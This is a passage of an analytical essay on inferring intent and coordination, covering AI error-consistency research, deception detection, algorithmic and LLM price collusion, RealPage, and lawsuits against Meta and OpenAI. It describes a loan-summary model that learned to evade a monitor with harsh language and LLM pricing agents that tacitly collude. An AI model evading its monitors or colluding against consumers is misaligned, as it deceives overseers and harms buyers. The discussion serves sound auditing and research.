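Agents also respond to one another. Rajcic and Søgaard imagine two mice that compete for the cheese and watch each other. If one moves away from the cheese, it may be bluffing or may have a poor sense of smell, and the other's best move depends on which is true. An observer has to model what each mouse expects of the other, and the calculation grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions. Companies that watch their rivals' prices are in a similar position.

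Rajcic and Søgaard are right that someone has to choose the description and the alternatives, but some choices lead to better predictions than others. If the mouse ignores a bowl of olives, hunger alone is a poor explanation of what it is after. An investigator also needs only a description of the insurer's goal that distinguishes between goals calling for different remedies, and it need not be the only correct one. If "refuse expensive claims" and "stay within budget" predicted the same response to every available remedy, the investigator wouldn't need to choose between them.

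The choice of alternatives is more worrying, because an investigator could adjust it until the insurer looked guilty. Cano Córdoba says everyone involved should ideally agree on the thresholds beforehand. They should agree on the list of alternatives beforehand too.

Rajcic and Søgaard also describe a method from Tom Everitt and colleagues that could help separate ability from willingness. Researchers first measure what an agent can do, and then how fully it uses that ability for a particular goal. For example, an insurer that finds most of its overpayments within days has shown it can check its own decisions. If it almost never finds a wrongful refusal, lack of skill is an unlikely explanation, but lack of an incentive to look is still plausible.

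### The Hot Mess of AI

An agent that pursues the wrong goal should make similar mistakes each time, while a confused one should make different mistakes. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, used this idea to study how AI models fail. They had models attempt the same task many times and divided the errors into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

*Bias* is how far the model's average answer is from the right one, and *variance* is how much its answers differ from one another. *Error-incoherence* is the share of error that comes from variance.

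Suppose two models that process health insurance claims each refuse 10% of valid claims. When staff submit the same 1,000 valid claims repeatedly, one model always refuses the same 100, so all its error is bias. The other refuses each claim about one time in ten. If payment counts as 1 and refusal as 0, its average answer is 0.9 instead of the correct 1. Its squared bias is 0.01 and its variance is 0.09, so 90% of its error is variance. A patient refused by the second model can probably succeed by resubmitting the claim, but resubmitting won't help with the first model.

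Hägele and colleagues tested Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and several sizes of the open model Qwen3. The tasks included difficult science questions, bugs to fix in real software, and questions about safety, such as how a model feels about being shut down. They collected at least 30 attempts at each task.

Errors became less consistent as the models reasoned for longer or took more actions, partly because harder questions take more reasoning. But even on the same science question or software task, longer attempts had much less consistent errors than shorter ones, though they were about as accurate. However, giving models a larger reasoning allowance made errors slightly more consistent for every model except Sonnet 4.

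Larger models did not reliably fix the problem. As the Qwen3 models grew, their errors became more consistent on easy questions and tended to become less consistent on the hardest ones, though the second trend was noisy. Averaging several answers to the same question reduced the variance, as expected. But an AI agent often can't average over several attempts once it has deleted a file or sent an email.

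Hägele and colleagues concluded that advanced AI's failures at complex tasks are more likely to resemble industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. This gives the accident view some support, but the models date from 2025, and developers have since released much more capable ones, so the trends may have changed. Most of the tasks also had clear right answers, and the researchers believed that nobody had set the models a seriously wrong objective. They warn that where the training objective is wrong, as it was for the hospital program that predicted cost instead of need, consistent errors could come to dominate as models improve.

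Inconsistent behaviour can also serve a consistent goal. If an insurer finds new grounds for refusing claims after each new rule, its reasons will look erratic even though its payments look very steady. The share of the error that comes from variance therefore depends on what the researcher measures.

### Are clever organisations messier?

Hägele and colleagues also report a small survey that one of them, Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, first published in 2023. Four people compiled a list of 60 entries, made up of AI models, non-human living things, well-known people and institutions. Five others ranked the list by intelligence, and another six ranked it by coherence, meaning how well a single consistent set of goals would explain each entry's behaviour. The participants did not know what the survey was testing.

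When one group thought something was more intelligent, the other group tended to think it was less coherent. This pattern held separately for organisations, AI models, and humans and other living things.

The survey records the impressions of 11 people, so it is weak evidence about how organisations actually behave. People may notice more contradictions in a government they read about every day than in a beetle. A large organisation also contains many people who want different things, which could make it look incoherent however intelligent it is. Even if the impressions are accurate, they are little help in judging any one practice. The insurer could be chaotic in most of what it does and still refuse expensive claims very consistently.

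### Why consistent error is not yet intent

The claims model that always refuses the same 100 valid claims may have learned to do so from bad labels, without anyone intending it. Consistent errors are unlikely to come from a random malfunction, but they could come from a systematic fault, a badly chosen target, a habit or a plan.

Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, make a similar point about deception. A stick insect, an opossum and a poker player all reliably mislead others, but only the poker player does so strategically. The stick insect's body shape fools predators, and the opossum plays dead by instinct when threatened. The poker player bluffs because of what the opponent will believe, and would act differently if the opponent believed something else.

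It can be hard to tell which kind of deception an AI model is using. Smith and colleagues discuss a model that Farquhar and colleagues trained to summarise loan applications. The training rewarded it for favouring applicants of certain nationalities, while a monitor penalised it for mentioning nationality. The model learned to describe applicants from the disfavoured countries in more critical language, which got past the monitor. It may have planned to deceive the monitor or just acquired a habit of writing harshly about some nationalities. Smith and colleagues think a habit is more likely because the training task was so narrow, but they say that only further investigation could settle the question.

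They suggest putting a model in closely related situations, changing what it believes and measuring how its actions change. Their example is a dog that whines at the door as if it needs the toilet, then goes out and plays. If the dog keeps whining even when its owner is clearly sceptical, it has probably just learned that whining opens the door. Researchers could tell the loan model that the monitor now penalises harsh language too. A model that was trying to get past the monitor should look for another way to mark down the same applicants, while one that writes harshly out of habit should continue to do so.

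This test works only if the model believes what the researchers tell it, which they would have to check separately. Smith and colleagues also think the beliefs and goals of current language models may be underdetermined. If so, even a long series of such experiments might not show whether the loan model was trying to deceive anyone.

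## Whether matching conduct shows coordination: the case of pricing algorithms

It was hard to establish why the loan model acted as it did, even though it was a single system. When several companies behave alike, an investigator also has to ask whether they are acting together. Competition lawyers have worked on that question for about a century, and it is open again now that companies use software to set prices.

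Suppose two petrol stations across the road from each other charge the same high price. Drivers pay the same whether the owners met and agreed on that price, or each owner watches the other's sign and doesn't cut the price because they expect the other to match any cut within the hour.

### Agreement and conscious parallelism

Section 1 of the US Sherman Act of 1890 forbids contracts, combinations and conspiracies that restrain trade, so a violation requires an agreement, though it can be unwritten. *Conscious parallelism*, in which rivals act alike because each watches the others, is legal by itself.

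*Algorithmic Collusion is Algorithm Orchestration* (Carissimo, Falniowski and colleagues, 2025) quotes a federal appeals court that called conscious parallelism undesirable but found it "close to impossible to devise a judicially enforceable remedy". A judge can order two owners to stop meeting. But to end conscious parallelism, the judge would have to set their prices or tell each owner to ignore the other's, which no competitor could do.

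Owners who have agreed on prices seldom admit it, so courts look for *plus factors*, facts beyond the matching conduct that make it more likely the firms agreed. Examples are meetings shortly before a price rise, private exchanges of price data, and a sudden change by every firm at once. The best-known plus factor is an act that would be against a firm's interest unless the others joined in.

The Supreme Court relied on this kind of reasoning in *Interstate Circuit v. United States* (1939). The manager of a Texas cinema chain had written to eight film distributors, asking each to supply its films to cheaper cinemas only if they raised their ticket prices. The letter named all eight as recipients. A distributor that imposed these terms alone risked losing business to the other seven, yet the distributors went along with the plan. The government had no direct evidence that they had talked to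 one another, but the Court inferred an agreement.

This plus factor is weaker in a market with only two or three sellers. Keeping a high price looks like a sacrifice only if the owner could win customers by cutting it. An owner who expects the station opposite to match any cut at once has nothing to gain from cutting, whether or not the two have an agreement. Some courts therefore give the factor little weight in such markets.

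### How high prices can last without contact

Suppose each station earns 10 a day when the two compete and 15 when both price high. A station that undercuts the other earns 22 that day. Each owner follows the same rule, pricing high until the other undercuts and competing every day after that.

An owner who undercuts gains 22 − 15 = 7 today and loses 15 − 10 = 5 every day afterwards. Let δ be the weight the owner gives to tomorrow's profit relative to today's, so that the following day's profit counts δ², and so on. The lost profit is then worth

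5δ + 5δ² + 5δ³ + … = 5δ / (1 − δ).

Undercutting doesn't pay if 7 ≤ 5δ / (1 − δ). Multiplying both sides by 1 − δ gives 7 − 7δ ≤ 5δ, so δ ≥ 7/12, or about 0.58. Most businesses that expect to be open next week value tomorrow's profit at far more than 58% of today's, so the high price can last indefinitely even though the owners have never spoken to each other.

The condition depends on how quickly the rival notices a price cut. If the other station took ten days to respond, the undercutter would collect the extra 7 on each of those days, and the condition would become δ¹⁰ ≥ 7/12, or δ of at least about 0.95. Software that checks rivals' prices every few minutes therefore makes high prices easier to sustain, even if nobody bought it for that purpose.

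The calculation shows that high prices can last, but not how they begin. If both owners always compete, each is also doing the best it can against the other. They might move from there to the high price by agreeing on it, or one might raise its price and wait to see whether the other follows. The second case is close to an invisible-hand explanation, except that both owners can see the pattern and probably like it.

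### What pricing programs learn to do

In 2020 the economist Emilio Calvano and colleagues showed that simple programs can learn such strategies by themselves. Their programs used *Q-learning*, in which a program learns by trial and error to estimate the long-run profit from each price, given the prices charged in the last round. Two programs sold competing products in a simulated market. They could not communicate and nobody told them to cooperate, but they settled on prices well above the competitive level. When the researchers made one program cut its price, the other responded by cutting its own, and then both prices rose again.

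Economists call this *tacit collusion*, meaning that sellers keep prices high without an agreement. *Algorithmic Collusion at Test Time* (Luo, Schoepflin and Wang, 2026) puts the practice the algorithms needed at about 1.5 million rounds. At one price change every 15 minutes, that would take more than 40 years, though a company could do the training in a simulation.

Stephanie Assad and colleagues (2024) studied a real market, German petrol stations. They had to infer which stations used pricing software from abrupt changes in how they set prices. Where two stations competed locally, margins rose after both adopted the software but not when only one did, as Lee (2026) recounts in *Who Leads and Who Collects*. Software that merely forecast demand better should have helped a station that adopted it alone, so the rise probably came from weaker competition, though the margins can't show whether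 there was any agreement.

Language models need far less practice than Q-learning to reach high prices. Sara Fish and colleagues reported in 2024 that pairs of GPT-4 agents did so within a few dozen rounds when told only to maximise long-run profit. The agents' written plans often mentioned the danger of a price war, but a model's stated reasons may not be what produced its action. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) reports that Fish's team tested this by planting worries about price wars in the agents' reasoning, and that prices became significantly higher. This counterfactual test is much better evidence of why the agents priced high than the plans alone. Slightly rewording the instructions also changed prices substantially.

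Later experiments varied the number and type of pricing agents. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) found that two language-model agents that gave weight to future profit priced about 22% above the competitive level, four priced 11% above it, and five priced 3% above it. Three agents could reach higher prices than two but took longer to do so. A language model paired with a Q-learning program never settled on a high price, because the Q-learning program could not interpret the model's attempts to cooperate.

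Agents may also keep prices high just because they happened to start there. *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* (2026) describes an experiment that started agents within five cents of the competitive price. They still learned to collude, even when they ran on a small model with seven billion parameters. The paper argues that such agents should have to be certified before they make market decisions.

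Lee placed models from four developers in a market with four firms and ran it 20 times for each of 11 combinations of models. On a scale where 0% is competitive profit and 100% is what a monopoly would earn, markets run entirely by Claude reached 79%, by Gemini 72% and by DeepSeek 24%. Markets run by GPT gained nothing over competitive profit, because prices drifted above the monopoly level and customers left. Lee used each developer's cheapest model at its lowest reasoning setting, so stronger models may behave differently.

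Mixing the models did not by itself reduce collusion. Of the mixed markets, only the one with one firm per model was significantly less collusive than the average single-model market. Gemini tended to set the high price that the others followed, but it earned less than Claude or DeepSeek, which priced a few cents below it. Once a market had settled, Gemini responded to a new price cut only about one time in five. High prices can therefore last with much weaker punishment than the petrol station calculation assumes, and an investigator who looks only for retaliation may miss them.

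### Are the designers colluding after all?

Carissimo and colleagues argue that results like Calvano's are not tacit collusion. The designer of a Q-learning program chooses how fast it learns, how often it tries a random price and how much weight it gives to future profit. In the well-known experiments, the researchers gave both programs the same settings, including the same schedule for trying fewer random prices over time. Real competitors would each choose whatever settings earned them the most.

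Carissimo and colleagues studied what competitors would choose by giving each of two imaginary designers 1,000 combinations of settings for a pricing program and simulating all one million pairings. In exactly one pairing, neither designer could earn more by changing only their own settings. Prices in that pairing were noisy and only slightly above the competitive level. The researchers concluded that steady high prices require designers to choose their settings jointly, and that doing so is explicit collusion even if the programs never exchange a message.

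Other work supports part of this argument. Wu and Zeevi (2026), in *Oblivious Learning and Collusive Pricing*, studied sellers who can include rivals' prices in their estimates of demand or ignore them. Ignoring rivals' prices can lead to high prices, but sellers who include them earn more, so each seller has reason to include them, and prices then fall to the competitive level. Most experiments also assume another kind of matching, that the programs change their prices at the same moment. Conjeaud, Abel and Kalogeratos (2026), in *Algorithmic collusion under asynchronous price updating*, found that collusion weakened when they didn't, though it was much more durable if each program could see its rival's current price.

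Luo and colleagues gave the most direct answer. They also let each designer choose in its own interest, but the options were already trained programs and different speeds at which they would keep adapting. After 10,000 rounds, or about three months of price changes every 15 minutes, they looked for choices that neither designer would want to change alone. One such outcome reached about 70% on the same profit scale and another about 50%. Programs that had trained together were excluded from this comparison and paired in a separate test, where they could exceed 80%, so prior coordination helps but isn't necessary. Collusion did not persist when one firm had lower costs than the other, as is usual in real markets.

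Lee's mixed markets are another partial answer, because the firms used models from different developers and many still priced high. But they all received the same instructions, which is also a kind of matching.

I think Carissimo and colleagues are right that someone should examine how designers choose their settings, but they infer too much from the result. Settings can match because two firms copied the same published default or bought the same product. We also can't expect real designers to find the one competitive pairing, because they don't know their rivals' settings and the simulations would have taken about 4,630 days without parallel computing. A designer who misses it may not have known better. The argument is much stronger when one vendor sets up the programs for several competitors, because one company then chooses the settings on both sides.

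### What an audit needs to see

Researchers have proposed several ways to check pricing programs for collusion, and each requires different access.

| What the auditor examines | What the auditor needs | What can mislead the audit |
|---|---|---|
| Patterns in prices | Both firms' prices, and simulations of the kind of program they use | The firms may use another kind of program |
| Profit the seller passed up | One firm's own record of prices and profits | A badly designed program also passes up profit |
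| Reactions to a forced price cut | Permission to run the programs and change one firm's price | A program may react the same way to any change |
| The whole strategy | Both programs' responses to every combination of prices | Punishment that never ends |

Carissimo and colleagues proposed the price test. If the designers of two Q-learning programs chose their settings competitively, both programs should produce similar, noisy prices near the bottom of the range. Steady high prices or regular cycles would suggest that the designers had coordinated. The test needs the least access, but it works only if the auditor knows what sort of program produced the prices. Carissimo and colleagues say nobody knows which algorithms companies use.

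An audit of passed-up profit relies on *regret*, which *The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms* (Hartline, 2026) defines as the average gap between what a program earned and what the best single choice would have earned over the same rounds. Suppose both petrol stations price high for 100 days and each earns 15 a day. If one had undercut every day while the other's prices stayed as recorded, it would have earned 22 a day, so its regret is 7 a day. If the two had been competing, no other price would have earned more than 10, and the regret would be zero. The audit thus quantifies the old plus factor of acting against one's own interest. It shares that factor's weakness, because it holds the rival's prices fixed and so ignores how the rival would have reacted.

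Conjeaud and colleagues forced one program to cut its price and recorded how the other reacted. They repeated this with untrained programs to see how much of the reaction came from learning. The comparison is important because retaliation may not be a strategy for keeping prices high. Other researchers have found programs that "punish" price rises as well as cuts, including programs whose prices were below the competitive level.

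*Auditing Algorithmic Collusion from Strategy Graphs* (Eschenbaum and Meylahn, 2026) examines what the programs would do in every situation, including ones that never arise. In the paper's simplest market, two firms each choose a low, middle or high price, giving nine possible pairs. The auditor stops the programs from learning and records which pair would follow each of the nine. If the programs compete, all nine lead straight to the pair in which both firms price low. If they collude with temporary punishment, any departure from the agreed price leads first to low prices and only then back up. In a map of this collusive strategy, the paths therefore pass through a bottleneck, which an auditor can spot without knowing anything about costs or demand.

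They tested this method on 1,800 pairs of Q-learning programs in a larger market. Three features of the maps, including the bottleneck, correlated with how collusive the profits were, with coefficients between 0.57 and 0.67 in absolute value. These correlations are strong enough to help decide whom to investigate, but too weak to convict anyone. The method also misses strategies that punish forever, like the one in the petrol station calculation. In the simplest market, 28 stable strategy pairs looked competitive on the map, but 27 of them contained a hidden high-price arrangement of this kind.

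All four audits detect weak competition better than they detect an agreement. A firm can fail all of them without having contacted its rivals. To show an agreement, an investigator would still need contracts, emails or evidence of who chose the settings.

### RealPage

RealPage, a Texas company, sells software that recommends rents to landlords. In late 2022, renters began suing RealPage and about 50 of the largest apartment owners and managers, alleging that the software let landlords collude to raise rents. The Justice Department and several states brought a separate case in North Carolina.

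A landlord who buys RealPage's software has a contract with the company but not with other landlords, so plaintiffs can allege a *hub-and-spoke* conspiracy, in which competitors coordinate through a company that deals with all of them. *Interstate Circuit* is the classic model, with the cinema manager as the hub. The law firm Perkins Coie calls the theory "far from foolproof" where rivals feed sensitive data into the same tool without dealing directly with one another. Courts have disagreed about whether to condemn shared pricing software outright or weigh its effects case by case. According to Davis Polk, another law firm, it has mattered a great deal whether the software used competitors' information.

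The evidence on rents is consistent with both coordination and independent pricing. Eschenbaum and Meylahn cite research that associates shared rental software with higher rents during economic recoveries, but software that only followed demand more closely would also raise rents in a recovery. The use of competitors' private data is better evidence of coordination, because a landlord acting alone would usually not want rivals to see its actual rents. It would have good reason to share them if it expected the others to do the same and to price accordingly.

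No court has decided which reading is right in the renters' case. *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters* (Strupp, 2026) reports that a federal court in Tennessee approved the settlements in October 2026. The fund is $359,925,000, and the defendants who settled deny all wrongdoing, according to the official settlement website, Angeion Group's *In re RealPage, Inc., Rental Software Antitrust Litigation (No. II)*. A company may settle because it is guilty or because a trial would be expensive and risky, so these cases shouldn't count as proven plans in a base rate.

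RealPage also settled with the Justice Department, which announced in November 2025 that the company would have to stop sharing competitively sensitive information among landlords. The states have continued separately, and nine of them obtained $7 million from LivCor, a Blackstone subsidiary, according to Law360's *Blackstone's LivCor Cuts $7M Rent-Fixing Deal With 9 States*. In September 2026 a group of states told the North Carolina court that RealPage's federal settlement did not end their claims against it, as Law360 reported in *States Say DOJ's RealPage Deal Doesn't Affect Their Claims*.

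### The new state laws

Several states have responded by regulating the software itself. California's Assembly Bill 325, which took effect on 1 January 2026, covers any "common pricing algorithm", meaning a method that two or more people use and that draws on competitors' data to influence prices. The law forbids using one as part of an anticompetitive agreement. It separately forbids coercing anyone into adopting a recommended price, but the law firm Greenberg Traurig points out that it doesn't define "coerces". Plaintiffs also no longer have to allege facts that tend to rule out independent action, although Mondaq notes that most California courts already took this approach at the start of a case.

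New York went further for housing and, since 15 December 2025, has banned landlords from using software that analyses other property managers' information to set rents, lease terms or occupancy levels. Connecticut's similar ban is narrower because it applies only to competitors' non-public data. Washington State has also restricted landlords' use of such data, according to MultiState's *Surveillance Pricing Laws*.

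RealPage sued in November 2025 to block New York's law, arguing that it restricts lawful advice and so violates the First Amendment. In April 2026 the company told the court that a new Supreme Court ruling against Colorado's ban on conversion therapy clarified the standard for judging New York's law (Dixon 2026, *RealPage Flags Justices' Therapy Ruling In NY Law Challenge*).

A practical advantage of New York's approach is that a regulator can check what data a program uses without proving what any landlord intended. But the approach may also restrict useful software. Terziev and Gulker (2026) argue in *Rent-setting algorithms require targeted regulation, not new laws* that pricing software can help or harm consumers, depending on the data it uses and the goals it is designed to meet.

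Hartline, Wang and Zhang (2026) prove in *The Computable but Not Learnable Information-Value-Free Equilibria and Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion* that in some games, programs that make full use of what they learn from past play can't avoid generating useful information about one another. They conclude that laws meant to suppress such information (they include California's and New York's among these) could block programs that compete. However, the proof relies on specially constructed games, and they cite other work in which learning programs reach the ordinary competitive outcome in price competition. California's main prohibition also applies only where there is an agreement.

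That requirement leaves a gap. In Lee's experiment, the models received only their own results and the prices that every firm had charged. If two shops each bought a language model, told it to maximise profit and let it track the other's public prices, they could end up with high prices without any agreement or coercion. Neither the Sherman Act nor California's law would clearly apply to the shops, and New York's ban covers only housing.

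### Beyond prices

Companies also act alike in matters other than price, and an investigator can ask whether any one of them would gain by acting differently. Suppose three health insurers all start refusing more valid claims. If patients can't compare refusal rates, each insurer saves money by refusing, whatever the other two do, which explains the match without an agreement. If patients could compare them, an insurer that paid more claims would win customers. If all three still kept refusing, an investigator would have better reason to look for meetings and messages between them.

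The same question applies to AI developers. If they all shorten their safety tests, competition is enough to explain it, because each developer gets its product out sooner by doing so, whatever the others do. If they all held back a profitable product in the same month, an agreement would be a more likely explanation, although that agreement might protect the public.

Refusals could also rise at all three insurers in the same month because of a single accident, if they use the same model and its vendor trained it on bad labels. To test this, one insurer could switch to a different model. If only its refusals fell, the shared model would be the likely cause. The vendor might also be the only company able to see that refusals were rising at all three, so an investigator should find out what the vendor knew and when.

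## Whether knowing about a harm amounts to intending it

Suppose the vendor's records show that an analyst saw refusals of valid claims rising at all three insurers and told a manager, who did nothing. The vendor can no longer claim it didn't know, but the records don't show that anyone there wanted patients refused. Many harms from AI turn out to be like this once outsiders see the company's files, because someone inside foresaw the harm.

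Tort law, which lets injured people sue for compensation, sometimes treats knowing that a harm will follow as intending it. In *Garratt v. Dailey* (1955), a five-year-old boy in Washington State moved a garden chair as a woman was about to sit on it, and she broke her hip. The state's highest court held that he acted with intent if he knew with substantial certainty that she would try to sit where the chair had been, even if he did not want to hurt her.

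That rule is hard to apply to a product with millions of users. A carmaker knows that people will almost certainly die in its cars next year, but few would say it intends their deaths. The American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, an influential summary of the law, therefore suggests limiting the rule to harm that the defendant knows will reach a particular person, or someone in a small group in one place. An insurer that knows which hundred patients its model will wrongly refuse next week is more like the boy with the chair than the carmaker.

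### The Los Angeles trial

The best-known recent test of what a company's foresight shows about its intent is a social media case. On 25 March 2026, a Los Angeles jury found that Meta, which owns Instagram, and Google's YouTube had negligently harmed a 20-year-old woman, called K.G.M. in court. She had started using YouTube at six and Instagram before her teens, and had developed depression and a distorted view of her own body.

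Section 230, a federal law, generally protects platforms from liability for what their users post, so her lawyers attacked the design of the apps instead. They pointed to infinite scroll, constant notifications, autoplaying videos and beauty filters, and called the result a "digital casino", according to Michigan Public's *Jury finds Meta and Google negligent in social media harms trial* (2026). The Salt Lake Tribune's *Meta and YouTube found negligent in landmark social media addiction case* (2026) also lists the algorithms that choose what each user sees next.

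The jury also saw internal documents. One from Meta said that to "win big with teens" the company must "bring them in as tweens". Another reported that users aged 11 were four times as likely to return to Instagram as to rival apps, although Instagram's minimum age was 13. K.G.M.'s lawyers argued that executives had known they were harming children and had continued for the money.

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, testified that safety had always been a priority and asked why people would keep using a product that gave them a bad experience. YouTube denied that it had designed its features to be addictive. The companies' lawyers stressed the abuse K.G.M. had suffered at home and pointed out that her therapist had never recorded social media as a factor in her illness.

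The obvious answer to Zuckerberg's question is that many smokers keep buying cigarettes they wish they could give up. But the two Meta documents show only that the company wanted children to start young and keep returning. A children's television channel that believed its programmes were good for children might write much the same thing. The age limit makes the documents more damaging, because Meta was studying the habits of children it had officially excluded.

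Whether the harm was a means or a side effect depends on which harm we consider. Instagram would have earned just as much if K.G.M. had scrolled for hours without becoming depressed, so her depression was a side effect. But Meta earns more when people spend longer on its apps, and a version of Instagram that children found easy to put down would probably earn less. If the designers chose the features for that reason, her compulsive use was a means, even if they never thought of it as harm.

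### What the jury found about malice

California allows punitive damages, which punish a defendant rather than compensate the victim, if the plaintiff proves "malice, oppression, or fraud" by clear and convincing evidence. Section 3294 of the California Civil Code defines malice as either conduct that the defendant intends to cause injury or "despicable" conduct with a "willful and conscious disregard" of other people's rights or safety. The second kind doesn't require any wish to harm them.

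Under the standard jury instruction in FormsWorkflow's *3945. Punitive Damages*, a person shows conscious disregard by knowing the "probable dangerous consequences" of their conduct and deliberately failing to avoid them. This is close to recklessness in the Model Penal Code, with a moral condition added. The notes to California's official jury instructions (CACI) quote a 1994 ruling that conscious disregard isn't enough unless the conduct is also despicable.

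The jurors answered yes for both companies to a single question on the *Verdict Form* about "malice, oppression, or fraud". Their answer doesn't show whether they thought Meta meant to injure children, knew of the danger and carried on, or deceived people. On a separate form for Meta, Los Angeles Superior Court's *Verdict Form* (2026), jurors had to decide whether the company knew or should reasonably have known that Instagram was likely to be dangerous for minors. They could answer yes even if the company had never noticed the danger.

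Some accounts of the verdict go beyond what the jury's forms recorded. *Landmark Verdicts Against Meta and YouTube Signal New Era*, a summary by the law firm Crowell & Moring, describes the companies as "malicious, fraudulent, and oppressive", replacing the form's "or" with "and". Michigan Public reported that the jury concluded both companies had deliberately built their apps to be addictive, but Meta's form contained no question about whether it had done so.

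The jury awarded $3 million in compensation and $3 million in punitive damages, with Meta to pay 70% of each. The Daily Journal, a legal newspaper, reported votes of 10–2 on negligence and 9–3 on damages. Nine votes are enough in a California civil trial. The jurors deliberated for about 43 hours and at one point struggled to agree about one of the two companies, according to Fox Business' *Jury finds Meta, Google liable in landmark social media addiction trial* (2026).

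YouTube's lawyers then asked for a new trial, arguing that no evidence showed the company "actually believed" it was harming young people and had ignored that belief (*Meta, YouTube Seek New Trial in Bellwether in Addiction Liability Case*, 2026). Judge Carolyn Kuhl rejected both companies' motions in June. K.G.M.'s lawyers quote her ruling in Social Media Victims Law Center's *Court Denies Meta and Google's Bid to Overturn Historic K.G.M. Verdict* (2026). She found substantial evidence that Meta had consciously disregarded the safety of minors and that YouTube had put its profits ahead of safety concerns. Her finding means that the evidence could support the jury's verdict, though a different jury might have interpreted it differently.

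Both companies filed notices of appeal in July, according to ABC News' *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction* (2026). Sunil (2026) reports in *Google and Meta denied new trial in social media addiction lawsuit* that Kuhl held that Section 230 doesn't cover their design choices, and that Meta expects a higher court to disagree. If it does, it could overturn the verdict without ruling on what the companies knew or intended.

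### Why deception is easier to prove

The day before the Los Angeles verdict, a jury in New Mexico ordered Meta to pay $375 million for misleading the public about the safety of its platforms. In August a judge ruling on the state's public nuisance claim ordered the company to pay another $567 million towards young people's mental health (Lopez, 2026, *New Mexico AG claims 'victory' after judge orders Meta to pay*). The two sums total $942 million, which Associated Press' *New Mexico attorney general hopes Meta ruling leads to Big Tech review* (2026) compares with Meta's profit of about $60 billion in 2025.

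A second New Mexico case concerned what Meta had told Facebook users about privacy, hate speech and misinformation. The jury found that Meta had lied wilfully on 26 occasions, according to Law360's *Meta Lied About Data Privacy, New Mexico Jury Finds*. The jury counted 43,899,720 violations, each with a penalty of up to $5,000. Hendricks (2026) reports in *'No corporation is too powerful'* that this came to about $219 billion, which the judge reduced to $25 billion in October.

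Documents are much better evidence of deception than of a wish to harm. An investigator can compare what a company told the public with what its staff told one another that week. If the two conflict, and the people who approved the public statement had read the internal messages, an honest mistake is hard to believe. But a company can lie about a danger without wanting anyone to be hurt, as Volkswagen did when it lied about its emissions to sell cars.

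In July, a federal judge preparing to try other states' claims against Meta called the states' proposed penalty of $1.4 trillion unreasonable and said Meta's figure of $4 million was "not even a slap on the hand" (Law360, *Judge Decries 'Extreme' Penalty Bids In Social Media MDL*). Meta settled with state attorneys general in August (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*).

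### The Raine family's claim against OpenAI

Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI in San Francisco in August 2025, four months after their 16-year-old son, Adam, died by suicide. He had talked to ChatGPT about suicide over several months. Their first complaint alleged that OpenAI had rushed its GPT-4o model to market despite concerns about safety. In October the family amended the complaint, and their lawyers said their theory of the case had changed from reckless indifference to intentional misconduct.

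The new claim relies on OpenAI's rules for its models. According to the amended complaint, the 2022 rules required ChatGPT to refuse to discuss self-harm. In May 2024, OpenAI instead told the model not to change the subject or end such a conversation. In February 2025, it removed suicide from its list of prohibited content and told the model to take care in risky situations. The family alleges that OpenAI made these changes to keep users engaged.

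If the claims about the changes are right, OpenAI weakened a safeguard on purpose, but that doesn't show it intended the deaths the safeguard might have prevented. The change has an innocent explanation, because crisis lines also try to keep distressed callers talking. To choose between these explanations, a court would need to know who proposed the new rules, what clinicians advised, and whether anyone had forecast their effect on usage.

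In its November 2025 answer, OpenAI denied causing Adam's death and blamed his "misuse" and "unforeseeable use" of ChatGPT. It said he had broken its terms of use and had had suicidal thoughts for years, and that the chatbot had urged him to seek help more than 100 times. Most of this defence is about who caused the death. Only the word "unforeseeable" directly concerns what OpenAI knew, and it is the hardest part to accept, because a company that writes rules for conversations about suicide has foreseen that users will have them.

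In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that about 0.15% of its users, or more than a million people, showed explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent in a given week. The estimate came after Adam died, so it doesn't show what the company knew before then. Knowing that many users are suicidal is also different from knowing that the chatbot makes them worse.

The case was still at an early stage when OpenAI answered, and no jury had weighed either account. Other plaintiffs have since chosen different claims. Eight states sued OpenAI separately on 14 October 2026, and Bernard and Hendrix found that their complaints had much in common with those against Meta. Two days later Tech Justice Law (2026), a legal advocacy group, announced three more suits, which accuse the company of negligence. Negligence is easier to prove than intent because plaintiffs need only show that OpenAI should have known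 of the danger, but a finding of intent can bring larger damages. Plaintiffs therefore choose which state of mind to allege partly for strategic reasons, so the allegation is weak evidence of what anyone at OpenAI was thinking.

### Whose knowledge counts as the company's

A company has no mind of its own, so courts usually start with its employees. In *New York Central & Hudson River Railroad v. United States* (1909), the U.S. Supreme Court allowed prosecutors to hold a railway responsible for illegal discounts that an employee had given as part of his job. Federal courts still attribute the acts and state of mind of an employee, even a junior one, to the company if the employee was doing the job and meant at least partly to benefit the company.

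California is stricter about punitive damages, requiring that an officer, director or managing agent acted with malice, or approved or knowingly allowed the conduct. A managing agent is someone with enough independent authority to set company policy. The insurer's head of claims would probably qualify, but a clerk who knew about the wrongful refusals would not.

Companies can't always escape this rule by hiring someone else to do the work. Horvitz & Levy's *Major v. Western Home* (2009) describes an insurer that hired an outside firm to process its claims. A California appeals court still upheld about $646,000 in punitive damages against the insurer.

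The question is harder when no single employee knows about the harm. Suppose a data scientist at the insurer knows that the old labels are unreliable, a clerk knows that patients with good evidence keep appealing, and an accountant knows that payouts have fallen sharply. None of them knows that the model is rejecting valid claims, but anyone who had all three facts would suspect it.

In *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987), a federal appeals court allowed a jury to combine what different employees knew and treat the bank as knowing all of it. A customer had repeatedly withdrawn more than $10,000 in cash by handing over several smaller cheques at once, and the bank had not reported the withdrawals as the law required. The trial judge told the jury that if three employees each knew part of the reporting requirement, the bank knew all of it. The appeals court approved this instruction,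 reasoning that companies divide up knowledge and should not escape liability by doing so.

Other courts have resisted this idea. In *United States v. Science Applications International Corp.* (2010), another federal appeals court refused to let the government combine what different employees knew to prove that a contractor had knowingly made false claims. It reasoned that a company could otherwise be punished for fraud even if nobody there knew the claims were false.

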